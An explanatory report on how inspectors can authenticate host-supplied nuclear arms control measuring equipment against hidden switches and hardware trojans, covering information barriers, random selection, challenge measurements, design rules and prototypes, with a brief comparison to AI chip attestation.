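# Authenticating host-supplied verification equipment against hidden switches and hardware trojans

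## Why inspectors may have to rely on equipment the inspected state supplies

Some arms control agreements let one state check another's declarations by measuring its weapons or weapon materials. The party that checks is the inspector, or "monitoring party" in American documents. The inspected state, or host, owns the items and controls the site. Because the items are secret, the host will often want to build, supply or store the measuring equipment. The inspector then needs evidence that nothing inside the equipment makes a false declaration pass. Specialists call the work of finding that evidence authentication.

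The United States and Russia were planning an arrangement of this kind around 2000. At Mayak in Russia, the US Department of Defense was building a store for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled warheads. Each sealed canister would arrive with a declaration that it held weapon-grade plutonium. A Russian-built machine would measure it and show a green or red light to the American inspectors, who could neither see the data nor touch the machine. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, describe two such machines, one to check every canister on arrival and a more thorough one to measure mass, isotopic mix and metallic form in a statistical sample from storage. They point out that if the inspectors cannot establish that the machine is credible, using it still means trusting the host, and it would be far cheaper to accept the declaration without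 measuring.

### Why the raw data stays inside the box

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which good detectors can turn into a detailed description of an object. The gamma-ray spectrum, a count of the rays at each energy, shows the plutonium's isotopic composition, which Russia classifies. Useful radiation data from a classified item is generally classified itself (MacArthur, *Information Barriers*, 2000). According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2010 history by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, British scientists who measured their own country's warheads concluded that someone with the raw data might be able to work out the design.

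Cliff and colleagues also describe the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on placing surplus weapon material under international monitoring. Its experts reviewed the available measurement methods, starting with those the IAEA already used elsewhere, and found that all of them could reveal weapon secrets to an inspector who saw the raw data. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also bars weapon states from passing on such information. The political scientist Jane Vaynman and a co-author regard this tension as the main obstacle to arms control in general, because monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

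*Information Barriers* (Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, 2001) argues against using a less precise instrument to protect sensitive information, because it also raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. The paper recommends measuring as accurately as possible behind an information barrier, meaning hardware, software and procedures that keep sensitive measurements inside a device and release only an agreed result. The idea predates the term. Development of a monitor for the pipes of uranium enrichment plants, whose operators had proprietary technology to protect, dates from the early 1980s, and the IAEA approved the instrument for use in its inspections. In "hide" mode, the monitor displayed only a conclusion, such as "low-enriched uranium confirmed", instead of the enrichment value.

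In the plutonium machines, the host places the closed container beside the detectors. A germanium detector records gamma rays, and a set of counters records neutrons. Computers inside a shielded cabinet calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 from the gamma rays, and the mass from the gamma rays and neutrons together. A comparison stage then compares each value with an unclassified threshold that both sides have agreed on. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the isotope ratio had to be 0.1 or less, and the mass had to exceed a minimum fixed for each facility. Only the yes-or-no result passes through a one-way data barrier to the lights outside. If the threshold is 2 kg, inspectors see the same green light for 2.1 kg as for 4 kg.

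When the measurement ends, the machine erases the raw data and intermediate results. Another circuit, the security watchdog, supplies power to all the other parts. If anyone breaches the cabinet, the watchdog cuts the power, and the memory loses its data because it can hold data only while powered.

Machines of this type make attribute measurements, which test whether an item meets an agreed threshold. A template measurement instead compares the item's radiation pattern with that of a reference item. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) note in *Authentication Procedures* that a template system may report only that two items are similar, without any physical analysis of the data.

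The machine usually has two modes. In open mode, with unclassified material in the chamber, the inspector can study the full data and the calculated values. In secure mode, the operators disconnect the monitors and close the barrier, and only the agreed result comes out. The inspector can usefully run the same unclassified tests in both modes and compare the results. But the inspector can never see the numbers while a real item is in the chamber, which is the only time a cheating host needs a false result.

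### Authentication, certification and the hidden switch

*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) gives the official American definition of authentication as the process by which the inspector gains "appropriate confidence" that the reported information reflects the true state of the item. The host uses a matching process, certification, to become confident that the equipment is safe to run in its facility and leaks no secrets.

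The IAEA has typically used "authentication" for checking that data is valid and "vulnerability assessment" for checking the equipment, whereas American writers often use "vulnerability assessment" for the host's own search for leaks. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, accepts "authentication" for checking both data and equipment. The inspector wants to trust the equipment and also to know that the data came from the specified device in the designated period and that nobody altered it afterwards.

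Authentication and certification are each fairly easy alone. *Information Barriers and Authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001) notes that strict access control would fully protect the secrets, and that ordinary safeguards methods, with every signal open to view, would fully satisfy the inspector. Each solution ignores the other side's requirement, and it is difficult to meet both with one machine. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) still described this as a continuing challenge after some thirty years of research, and a harder one when the equipment contains programmable devices.

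Inspectors most fear a hidden switch, which is any concealed feature that lets the host force a false result when it chooses. The switch may be in software or hardware, and may respond to a transmitted signal or to particular circumstances. A hardware trojan is one way to build such a switch. It is a malicious change to a circuit or chip that usually stays dormant until something triggers it.

Authentication also has to catch honest mistakes, and testing works well for those. The inspector puts known radioactive sources in front of the machine and sees whether the right lights come on. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, defines a hidden switch as a feature that makes equipment perform correctly during testing but give altered results in actual use. More tests of the same kind do not help much, because the inspector does not know the trigger.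 Geelhood and colleagues remark that testing alone would find the switch only if someone compelled the host to supply the trigger. The inspector therefore has to examine what the machine is made of as well as what it does.

The adversary is a state that wants to keep weapon material while getting credit for giving it up. Cliff and colleagues report that Norwegian experts who reviewed British work on the subject described two ways of doing this with a warhead: remove some of the fissile material before the measurement, or present an imitation that emits similar radiation. A hidden switch would make both easier, since the imitation would no longer have to fool a detector. The state also has laboratories and engineers, and it can have the device to itself for long periods.

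MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) start from a less hostile picture in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. They assume that both parties are committed to the agreement and leave other cases aside. They add that most treaties are reciprocal, so a host tempted to abuse its position knows it will soon be the inspector. This reasonably explains why two governments would cooperate on a design, but it is a weaker reason to trust the result, because a government that had decided to cheat would keep cooperating in much the same way, and some inspectors in a multilateral treaty never act as host.

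### Who builds the machine

American guidance on these questions took shape quickly. A working group on information barriers formed in January 1999 and met the next month at a workshop at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque. *The Functional Requirements and Design Basis for Information Barriers* (Fuller, 2012) summarises the workshop. A government task force on authentication followed in September 2000. In *Information barriers* (2001), the working group's present and former chairs set out the American position that, without an agreement to share weapon design secrets, protecting them takes priority over the inspector's need for confidence in the measurement.

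Host supply follows fairly naturally from that ranking, and Kouzes and Fuller call it "the most likely scenario" for sensitive items. They were predicting what governments would accept, not describing a technical necessity. In most IAEA safeguards inspections, the inspecting side designs and builds the instrument, but weapon states have tended to insist on making the equipment that measures their warheads.

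In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz treats the last party to have had sole control of the equipment as its supplier. A commercial instrument that the host bought and kept ready for the inspection therefore counts as host-provided, whoever manufactured it.

The host benefits most when it supplies the equipment, because it knows the machine, has already certified it, and can limit what the inspector does with it. The inspector bears the risk that the equipment contains a hidden switch, and often has very little opportunity to look for one.

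When the inspector supplies the equipment, the inspector knows the machine, but the host has to worry that it records or transmits something it should not. The host will want to take it apart first, and the Trilateral Initiative's working group expected such a review of an IAEA-built system to last up to 18 months. If the host carries out that review in private, it becomes the last party with sole control of the machine, which then counts as host-supplied under Brotz's definition. The working group preferred to have the states build several copies, with the IAEA taking a sample away for review and sealing the others. Some designers still favour inspector supply for at least part of a device.

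Each side wants to be the last to examine the machine alone, but only one can be. MacArthur and colleagues propose joint supply. The two parties design the system together, and the host certifies several finished copies. The inspector then randomly selects one copy to use and others to take home for examination. Any remaining copies stay in storage under joint seal as spares. After joint tests, the chosen copy measures the real item. The host never has to use a machine it has not certified, and the inspector can take apart an apparently identical copy.

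The protection depends on custody. The host must know that nobody has touched the copies since certification, and the inspector must know that nobody has touched the chosen copy since the draw, even though the host controls the site. *Joint Development* (MacArthur 2011), which draws on the AVNG, a Russian plutonium measuring system, argues that joint work can show that equipment could work but not that it is working. According to the paper, real collaboration is feasible on paper designs but difficult in fabrication, the process requires a lot of travel and paperwork, and it can give a false sense of security. Joint supply reduces the inspector's risk, and the remaining risk arises after the design is finished.

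### Where tampering could enter

Kouzes and Fuller divide a machine's life into design, fabrication, installation and operation, which includes storage and repair. Each stage gives the host a different way to tamper with the machine.

At the design stage, complexity is a risk because a part that only its manufacturer understands can more easily contain a hidden feature. The inspector must either reverse-engineer such a part or trust it. The guidance may therefore favour an older, simpler processor over a powerful new one with features the task does not need.

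Even if the design documents show nothing wrong, the machine can be fabricated differently. A component may not match its drawing, and the installed program or firmware (the software stored in a device that controls its hardware directly) may not match the source code that the inspector reviewed. The inspector can ask to watch the fabrication and to test randomly chosen parts, destructively if necessary.

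Installers assemble the equipment on the host's site, where someone could swap a part before the inspector sees the finished system. The acceptance tests that the parties normally run at this stage reveal bad design, faulty assembly and broken parts.

The inspector has less access to the machine once it is in use. The host operates it under observation, and a trigger signal might arrive from outside. This is one reason for the shielded cabinet, which blocks remote commands as well as keeping secret information from leaking out. Tolk notes that the inspector can no longer take a system away for laboratory examination after it has measured a sensitive item. Later study therefore has to rely on duplicates of the machine that produced the green light.

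Storage between visits may give the host its longest time alone with the equipment. The host could change the software or tamper with the spares and the reference sources used for testing. To guard against this, inspectors use tamper-indicating devices, which are seals, tags or enclosures meant to show whether something has been opened or replaced. They also point cameras at these devices, so that an intruder has to defeat both at once. Repairs require repeating part of the authentication, because each replacement is a new component with its own history. The inspector can choose the replacement at random from the spares and take a second one home to examine.

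How much authentication is enough is a political decision. Kouzes and Fuller describe a scale from level 0, unauthenticated, to level 4, the most authentication that is economically possible. They set level 1 as the minimum for any monitoring equipment and prefer level 3. Kouzes and colleagues expect cost and time to rise ever more steeply as the required confidence increases toward 100%, which it can never reach.

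### The same problem in AI chips

An international agreement on AI could raise a similar problem if it relied on chips to report what their owners compute. The usual proposal is remote attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. Inspectors could rely on the signature only if they could rely on the chip's root of trust, the component, usually a small circuit holding a secret key, on which the rest of the device's security depends. The host would own the chips, keep them in its own buildings and have secrets to protect, such as the models it trains. Even chips made by a foreign company would be host-supplied in Brotz's sense, because the host would have had them to itself before any inspector arrived. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which compares the two fields, judged that states would probably accept less costly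 verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a relatively low priority for them, though the difference might narrow as the risks became more pressing. The hardware also differs, since the planners at Mayak could ask for an old, simple processor, whereas nobody can train a frontier AI model on one.

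## What theory says about finding a hidden switch

An ordinary fault tends to show up eventually in use, but the builder of a hidden switch can choose trigger conditions that a tester is unlikely to create.

### What testing can and cannot rule out

If a machine gives the right result on 50 reference items, drawn at random from the kinds of item it will measure, an inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that it gives wrong results on no more than about 6% of such items. The conclusion does not extend to other items or other conditions, and the host knows roughly what the tests will cover. Kouzes, Hansen and Pitts (2002) write in *Introduction to Methods Demonstrations for Authentication* that functional testing shows that a system performs correctly, "but only for a limited set of conditions".

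A rare enough trigger can escape almost any number of tests. Waksman (2014), in *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, describes a simple selector circuit to which someone has added 64 extra input bits. The circuit works normally unless those bits match one particular key. There are about 18 billion billion possible keys, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Randomized fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random inputs, has the same difficulty.

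The cryptographers Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues have proved a more general limit. Their paper, *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, distinguishes "cheat codes", which are inputs that make a chip misbehave, from "time bombs", which make it misbehave after a certain number of uses. If testers can run at most T tests on a single chip, a hostile manufacturer can make one that gives correct outputs T times and almost always wrong ones afterwards. The chip can also store the test inputs, so that it still gives correct outputs for them if they are repeated later. Testing will not expose such a chip. Monitoring it in use will expose it only if the monitor has another way to work out the correct outputs, which an inspector outside an information barrier does not have.

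A similar calculation applies to cheat codes. If a chip gives a wrong answer on one input in every T, the chance that T random tests all miss the bad inputs is (1 − 1/T)^T, or about 37% when T is large. An inspector can lower this chance by doubling the number of tests, but a host that expects this can make the trigger half as common.

Chakraborty and colleagues also describe a design that uses twelve copies of a chip, all of which may come from one hostile manufacturer. The tester compares six of them with a trusted reference, using a random number of tests below T, so the manufacturer cannot know when testing will end. In use, a small trusted circuit sends each input to a randomly varied subset of the chips and stops if their answers disagree. This arrangement either almost certainly catches the cheating or limits wrong outputs to a small fraction, on the order of 1/T. Chakraborty and colleagues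 conjecture that two chips would be enough.

The result is useful, but arms control meets few of its conditions. The inputs must be independent random draws, whereas the host chooses which warhead components to present. Chips working as designed must not carry information over from one calculation to the next. The proof also covers only triggers that arrive through a chip's ordinary digital inputs. A very small fraction of wrong answers may be enough for a host that needs just one false green light.

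### The concealed function and the channel that activates it

In 2007 specialists from VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute, and Sandia National Laboratories proposed dividing a hidden switch into a concealed function, meaning hardware or software that alters the result, and a concealed control channel, through which someone activates it (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, *Trusted Processor*, 2007). The host needs both, so an inspector who blocks the channel gains protection even without finding the function.

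A hidden switch can be very hard to find. Kryukov and colleagues recommend examining hardware and software down to the smallest indivisible part, which for software is a single processor instruction. They consider it certain that an examiner with complete software documentation will find any switch. That is probably too optimistic about human readers, even though they would have every instruction available to read. Kryukov and colleagues make no such claim for hardware, because the documentation available to an inspector does not show how the silicon inside a component is arranged. They suggest buying components on the open market from different makers, and choosing ones with a standard test interface that lets the inspector check assembled circuit boards without damaging them.

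The inspector has more options against the channel. Detectors can back up the shielded cabinet by monitoring for command signals and resetting the equipment if one arrives. The parties can also generate noise to jam a suspected channel, but they have to guess which frequency ranges it would use.

Shielding blocks a signal from outside, but not a time bomb, which needs no signal, or a command that the host's operator enters through the control panel. The radiation being measured could also carry a signal, since the detectors have to receive it and the host supplies the object that emits it. A host could in principle prepare an imitation warhead with a distinctive feature that triggers the switch.

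Computer scientists have proposed defences against triggers of this kind, which reach a chip as part of its normal data. Waksman proposes circuits that scramble data inside a processor, so that the pattern that would activate a backdoor missed by earlier checks never reaches it. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) combines scrambling with testing. In its scheme, as Chakraborty and colleagues describe it, a trusted circuit splits each input into three shares and sends them to three separate chips, none of which can detect a cheat code from its own share. Several such groups of three work on the same input, and the trusted circuit takes the majority answer. To guard against time bombs, testers first run each chip a random number of times, up to T. The device must then stop after about T/2 uses, because the guarantee no longer holds beyond that point.

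The same split is useful for software. Kouzes and colleagues note that a mass-market program can match a copy the inspector bought anonymously and still contain a weakness that was there from the start. Exploiting the weakness would probably take a trigger, and the host's custom code would be a natural place to hide one. They conclude that the inspector should analyse the custom code in detail, because blocking the trigger there is more practical than clearing the whole commercial product.

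### Challenge measurements

An inspector can also try to make the host use the switch at the wrong moment. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (Pitts, 2009) describes the hidden switch as a way to play a "shell game" with weapon material and proposes challenge measurements to detect it.

A challenge is most useful when the inspector knows that the correct result is red. Suppose the host has put an imitation in one of 20 identical containers and plans to force a green light when the machine measures it. The inspector arranges for some containers to hold ordinary material that should fail, and shuffles them all so the host cannot tell which one is in the chamber. The host must then either leave the switch off and risk its imitation failing, or force green every time and pass a container that should have failed. If one measurement in ten is a challenge, a host that forces green in 20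 measurements has about a 12% chance of never meeting one.

This works only if three conditions hold. The inspector must know what is in the challenge container from a source other than the machine under test. The machine must run in secure mode, with the same procedure, timing and operators as in a real inspection. Neither the host's staff nor the machine may be able to distinguish a challenge from a real item. The last condition is especially hard to meet, because a switch that detects a mark on the host's imitation would stay off during every challenge, however well the inspector had shuffled the containers.

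In their 2012 paper on joint supply, MacArthur and colleagues doubt that an inspector could meet these conditions at a real site. A realistic test object contains kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the measurement has to take place in the host's facility. They think standards that the host owns and the inspector trusts are possible to produce, though not simple. But they find it hard to imagine getting one into the machine without the host knowing which it is.

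They suggest a pulse generator as an alternative, which would feed artificial neutron and gamma-ray signals into the electronics. The inspector could switch between signals without moving any plutonium. This would test everything except the detectors. Kouzes and Fuller similarly suggest using pulses recorded from a comparable system or produced by a mathematical model, which would also cover a wider range of cases than the available physical sources. The generator would also need authenticating, and the 2012 paper notes that nobody had studied either option in detail.

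In *Defining the Questions*, a related proposal from a May 2010 workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues suggest borrowing the double-blind experiment from other sciences. The machine would encode its results so that neither side immediately knew whether an item had passed. This would make it harder for the host to work out which signal to imitate, and might make it less inclined to try deception.

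### The arithmetic of random selection

Challenges test the machine the host has supplied. Random selection, which joint supply relies on, puts the host at risk before the measurement. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection "perhaps the most powerful" authentication tool.

A simple illustration, which does not come from any published inspection scheme, shows how much protection it can give. The host supplies N units and has secretly subverted k of them. The inspector draws one at random for use and n others for examination. The host succeeds if the unit in use contains a switch and the examination finds nothing. If the examiners always recognise a subverted unit, the host's chance of success is

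P = (k/N) × C(N−k, n) / C(N−1, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first factor is the chance that the inspector uses a subverted unit. The second is the chance that all n examined units are clean, given that one subverted unit has already gone into use.

If the host supplies ten units and three are set aside for examination, subverting more units raises the chance that a subverted unit goes into use, but also the chance that one reaches the laboratory.

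| Subverted units | Host succeeds, perfect examination | Perfect examination finds a switch | Host succeeds, examination finds a switch half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 91.7% | 22.6% |
| 6 | 2.9% | 96.7% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 12.5% |

If the examiners are perfect, the host does best by subverting two units, which gives it a 13.3% chance of success. Examining more units would help only a little, because even if the inspector took all nine of the others apart, the host could subvert a single unit and have a 10% chance that it was the one in use. To get below 10%, the inspector also needs a larger batch. With 20 units and nine examined, the host's best chance falls to 5.3%.

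The quality of the examination makes a larger difference. If examiners recognise a subverted unit only half the time, the host should subvert five of the ten, and its chance of winning rises to about 22.6%. If they can never recognise one, the host should subvert all ten and will always win. The random draw then achieves nothing, because every unit is subverted. The true detection rate therefore matters most, and researchers have measured it in experiments on chips.

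MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, make this point without the arithmetic. They warn that random selection is not a panacea, because the draw alone does not authenticate anything. It moves the examination to the inspector's own laboratory, where the inspector has enough time and access to reverse-engineer the equipment completely. But it also makes custody after the draw harder, particularly for a large machine deep inside the host's country.

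A lapse in custody increases the host's chance of success. If the host has a 5% chance of secretly replacing the unit after the draw, its overall chance against perfect examiners rises from 13.3% to 15%. For the same reason, Kouzes and colleagues want the host's right to examine the equipment privately to end at the moment of selection.

MacArthur and colleagues recommend building the machine from small modules, so that the parties can afford more copies and the inspector can carry some of them home. Their example is a neutron detector made of six separate slabs. But very small modules are easier to lose track of. The inspector also has to select copies of every type of module that could hold a switch, because the host will prefer to hide one in whichever type gets the weakest examination.

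The calculation also assumes that the draw is random, and people are poor at choosing at random. Hauck and colleagues consulted an organisational psychologist and the scientific literature on stage magic, where performers routinely steer a volunteer towards a particular card. A host could steer inspectors by setting deadlines, making some units easier to reach or giving some units longer power cords. The inspectors might still sincerely believe that the choice was their own. A host that could steer the choice completely could subvert just one unit and succeed every time, even against perfect examiners.

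They advise inspectors to choose as a group and to pick both units before deciding which to use and which to take home. Inspectors should occasionally swap the two at the last minute, and seal both immediately in case someone substitutes another unit during a distraction. Dice or a random number generator would take human preference out of the choice. Random choices were also part of the demonstration of the AVNG, the Russian plutonium measuring system.

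### Deterrence, repetition and false alarms

A host deciding whether to cheat has to weigh its chance of success against the risk of exposure. In the example with perfect examiners, the strategy that gives it a 13.3% chance of success also carries a 53.3% risk that the inspector finds a switch. A more cautious host would subvert only one unit, for a 10% chance of success and a 30% risk of exposure. On average, this is worthwhile only if the host values a successful deception at more than three times the harm from exposure. If examiners miss half the switches, the risk falls to 15% and the threshold to one and a half times the harm. An inspector can therefore deter cheating with an examination that is far from certain to catch it, provided that exposure has serious consequences.

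Repeated inspections strengthen deterrence when the host has to deceive the inspector every time. If each of five inspections uses a new batch and a new draw, the host's chance of deceiving the inspector all five times is about 4 in 100,000. A single draw at the start of a treaty gives much less protection, because the same subverted machine could then pass every item.

If the host needs only one false result, repeated inspections give it more chances to get one. A host that subverts one unit in every batch, and stops once it succeeds, has a one in four chance of getting its false result before the inspector finds a switch. Whether more inspections help therefore depends partly on how much the host could gain from one success, such as hiding a single warhead.

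False alarms limit how severely the inspector can respond. Suppose examiners wrongly suspect 5% of clean units. If they examine three units per inspection, an honest host has a 14% chance of falling under suspicion at each inspection and a 79% chance over ten inspections. If one host in 20 cheats, by subverting two units in ten, fewer than one alarm in five will involve a cheating host. A government that knew this would hesitate to leave a treaty over one suspicious circuit.

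The inspector can re-examine a suspicious unit by another method. Kouzes and Fuller expect authentication to find accidental flaws as well as deliberate ones, so a cheating host can claim that a switch is a design error and offer to repair it. Hauck and colleagues raise the opposite risk, that a machine reports a weapon where there is none. They expect this could provoke a backlash from local groups, so they want authentication to satisfy local citizens as well as national leaders.

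## Design studies: making equipment simple enough to inspect

How often examiners recognise a subverted machine depends a good deal on its design. In August 2000 the United States demonstrated a plutonium measuring machine with an information barrier at Los Alamos. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that it had five computers, four to collect data from the detectors and a fifth to combine the results and interact with the user.

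Geelhood and colleagues later reviewed the machine's design from an inspector's point of view. They concluded that one of the other computers could have done the fifth one's work, leaving the inspector one less computer and operating system to examine. The card that controlled the display contained a reprogrammable chip, and the designers had provided no way to check what program it was running. A simple circuit held the final result and was meant to protect it from software changes, but the fifth computer's software could easily override it.

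Such weaknesses are expensive to correct later. Buying software without its source code saves a little time and money at first, but the inspector then has to pay to reverse-engineer it. At Mayak, both costs came out of the same budget. Kouzes and colleagues regard the initial design as the most important stage for authentication.

### What each design rule removes

Geelhood and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, wrote guidelines for the Russian designers of the Mayak machines. The guidelines went through seven revisions between November 2000 and July 2001. Most of the rules close off a place where a host could put a hidden switch or the signal that triggers it.

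| Design rule | Hiding place it removes |
|---|---|
| Hand over all source code, compilers and build instructions | Program features that the design documents leave out |
| Ground the wires of unused connectors | Spare inputs that could carry a trigger |
| Fit no more memory than the task needs | Room for unexamined code or a stored false measurement |
| Use a minimal operating system, or none | A mass of code that the inspector cannot read |
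| Use identical modules throughout | Variations that each need a separate examination |
| Use two-layer printed boards, with both sides open to a camera | Buried wires and late additions |
| Give every button press the same electrical length | Triggers based on how long the operator presses |
| Keep the machine from sensing whether it is in open or secure mode | A switch that stays off whenever the inspector can see the data |

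A written overview of a program will probably omit any feature that someone has secretly added. The source code has to include that feature, provided that the inspector can compile the code and get exactly the program that the machine runs. The guidelines' documentation rule therefore calls for both the source code and copies of the host's own compilers.

Geelhood and colleagues consider Microsoft Windows very undesirable because it is too complex, it has undocumented features, its source code is not available, and an inspector would have almost no chance of noticing that someone had corrupted it. They prefer an application that boots the computer itself. Kütt and Glaser report that the next American machine of this type nevertheless ran Windows XP Embedded, although its information barrier used a simple 8-bit microcontroller with custom software.

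Some of the rules conflict. A chip in a socket is easy for an inspector to remove and take home, but also easy for the host to replace. The guidelines recommend sockets for the chips that the inspector will select at random and solder for the rest. They also advise against chips whose connections are hidden underneath, since a photograph cannot show them.

Geelhood and colleagues concluded that designers could build a machine that met the guidelines, but the United States had no prototype that did so. The guidelines are based on the judgement of experienced engineers, and nobody had yet measured how many hidden switches following them would expose. They also cover circuit boards much more thoroughly than the inside of a chip, which cameras cannot show.

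### Five levels of assurance

PNNL also adapted the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, to create the level 0 to level 4 scale that Kouzes and Fuller describe. The standard has seven levels, and most commercial evaluations aim for the third or fourth. Kouzes, Cash and colleagues (2002) write in *Authentication Assurance Levels* that arms control needed a different scale because evaluators have to work around information barriers and rule out sophisticated, deliberate subversion.

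*A Review of the IAEA Vulnerability Assessment Level Scheme* (DeVaney, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) sets out what each level above 0 requires. At level 1, the customer can identify the equipment's version, knows how to install it and has a description of how to operate it, and an independent evaluator tests whether it behaves as described. Equipment with a hidden switch would pass, because the tests cover only the behaviour the developer has disclosed.

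Level 2 adds documented tests by the developer, some of which the evaluator repeats, and a check against known methods of attack. At level 3, the developer must also secure its development site and control every change to the design, and the evaluator must understand how the subsystems connect. Level 4 is the first at which the evaluator reads a sample of the source code and considers attackers with some motivation and resources.

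That version dates from December 2001. Four months earlier, in *Authentication Assurance Level Application to the Inventory Sampling Measurement System*, DeVaney, Kouzes and colleagues (2001) had proposed level 3 for one of the Mayak machines, but with a stricter definition. It required the developer to hand over the source code of the whole system and the machine to be "highly resistant to exploitation", a requirement borrowed from the top two levels of the Common Criteria. Under the December definition, a machine could reach level 3 without anyone reading its program, so a treaty that required only "level 3" would leave open the most important question, whether anyone has to read the program.

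The August document specified level 3 rather than level 4 partly because Russian developers did not know the Common Criteria well, which made the stricter requirements hard to explain in time. The December review also found a deeper difference in how evaluators treated risk. Russian evaluators aimed to guarantee that a risk no longer existed, whereas American and West European evaluators expected some risk to remain and tried to manage it. A graded scale makes sense only to people who accept that some risk will remain.

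### Commercial or custom parts

A standard commercial part gives the inspector a large advantage because its manufacturer sold the same product to thousands of customers without knowing that one copy would be used in a weapons inspection. The inspector can also buy a copy anonymously, which American documents call a "blind buy", and compare it with the host's.

DeVaney, Kouzes and colleagues thought that if an operating system's developer was not Russian, a bit-by-bit match with a blind-bought copy might make it unnecessary to examine the source code. A month earlier, the PNNL guidelines had warned against Windows, although Geelhood, Kouzes and Hansen worked on both documents. The two documents disagree because they address different risks. A match guards against changes by the host but not against weaknesses present in every copy, and a large operating system is likely to have many of those.

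The guidelines do not require the inspector to have the source code for the code inside a standard processor if the manufacturer has fixed that code in the silicon, the host cannot change it without destroying the chip, and the chip sells widely enough for the inspector to buy another for comparison. But comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, because chips with the same markings can differ inside.

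Commercial equipment has also become less suitable. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a commercial radiation detector with limited functions might have been acceptable twenty years earlier. Most current models have wireless links and smartphone interfaces, and many run proprietary code that the parties could not openly share. Manufacturers added these features for ordinary customers, but each gives a host another possible way to trigger a hidden switch.

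A custom part can leave all of this out. Polack and colleagues describe a radiation portal monitor made of separate modules, with two-layer circuit boards that inspectors can check by eye or with X-rays. But whoever makes a custom part for arms control knows what it is for. The host could order two identical-looking versions of a custom chip and swap them after the inspection.

White (2015), in *Trends in Hardware Authentication*, blamed market forces for counterfeit parts and the steady growth in functions. As a compromise, White suggested that specialists design one processor board for many kinds of verification, starting from a small hobbyist product. More people would examine a shared board than a one-off design, but it would also be a more valuable target, since one successful subversion could work in several different instruments.

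### Custom chips, programmable chips and general processors

The processor is usually the most complex part of the machine and therefore the hardest to authenticate. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), from Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), compares three options by cost and by how much unneeded functionality they carry: a custom chip; a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture; and a general-purpose processor running custom software.

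Their framework covers the processor from written requirements to daily use. The inspector needs evidence that the design does exactly what the requirements ask, that no intermediate development step has added anything, that the finished hardware matches the design, and that nobody changes it in operation.

A custom chip can do well on the first of these points because it needs to contain only the agreed functions. But it is hard to confirm that the hardware matches the design, because the factory fixes the chip's functions in the silicon and Geelhood and colleagues did not see how an inspector could read them back. Producing a few dozen chips is also expensive.

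The guidelines favour FPGAs over custom chips because the inspector can rebuild an FPGA's configuration from the design files and compare it with what the chip contains. Ordinary FPGAs load their configuration at every power-up, which gives the host repeated chances to change it, so the guidelines favour a type that accepts only one configuration and lets the inspector read it out afterwards. Preferring FPGAs seems sound, but the readout relies on circuits inside the same chip, so it is better evidence against a changed configuration than against a changed chip.

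A general-purpose processor is cheap and easy to buy anonymously. But the parties don't design it themselves, so the inspector usually has no complete hardware design to check and has to accept many functions the measurement does not need.

In a companion paper, *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems* (2016), Brotz and Hymel planned to assess the value and cost of each authentication method. Negotiators would need those figures to choose among the three options, since a slightly more capable chip might be worth having if the extra examination were cheap.

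### Prototypes from Brookhaven and Princeton

Brookhaven National Laboratory began developing one of the first information barriers, CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), in the late 1980s. Kütt and Glaser describe it as an attribute machine with a germanium detector, commercial conversion electronics and a 16-bit Intel processor. It ran custom software without a general-purpose operating system, an approach PNNL recommended a decade later. Many later machines were more complicated, although the British-Norwegian device used an 8-bit microcontroller.

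Researchers at Princeton University have since built two cheap prototypes that compare an item with a template. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, describes the first, which uses a small commercial computer called the Red Pitaya. The parts cost about $700, including $260 for the Red Pitaya and $140 to $220 for the detector's high-voltage supply. For the second, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe home computer, whose MOS 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s.

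| | Red Pitaya device | 6502 device |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Two ARM cores at 866 MHz, plus an FPGA | One 6502 at 1 MHz |
| Software | Linux, with C++ and Python programs | About 4,000 bytes of machine code |
| Detector | Sodium iodide | Sodium iodide |
| Energy resolution at 662 keV (lower is sharper) | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Counts in one measurement | About 175,000 | 262,144 |
| Time for one measurement | 1 minute | 2 to 3 minutes at the count rate expected in an inspection |
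| Trial measurements | 50 valid, 50 invalid | 150 valid, 150 invalid |

In both trials, a cobalt-60 source represented the genuine item. The researchers made an invalid item by adding a weak caesium-137 source, which raised the count rate by about 7% in the Red Pitaya trial.

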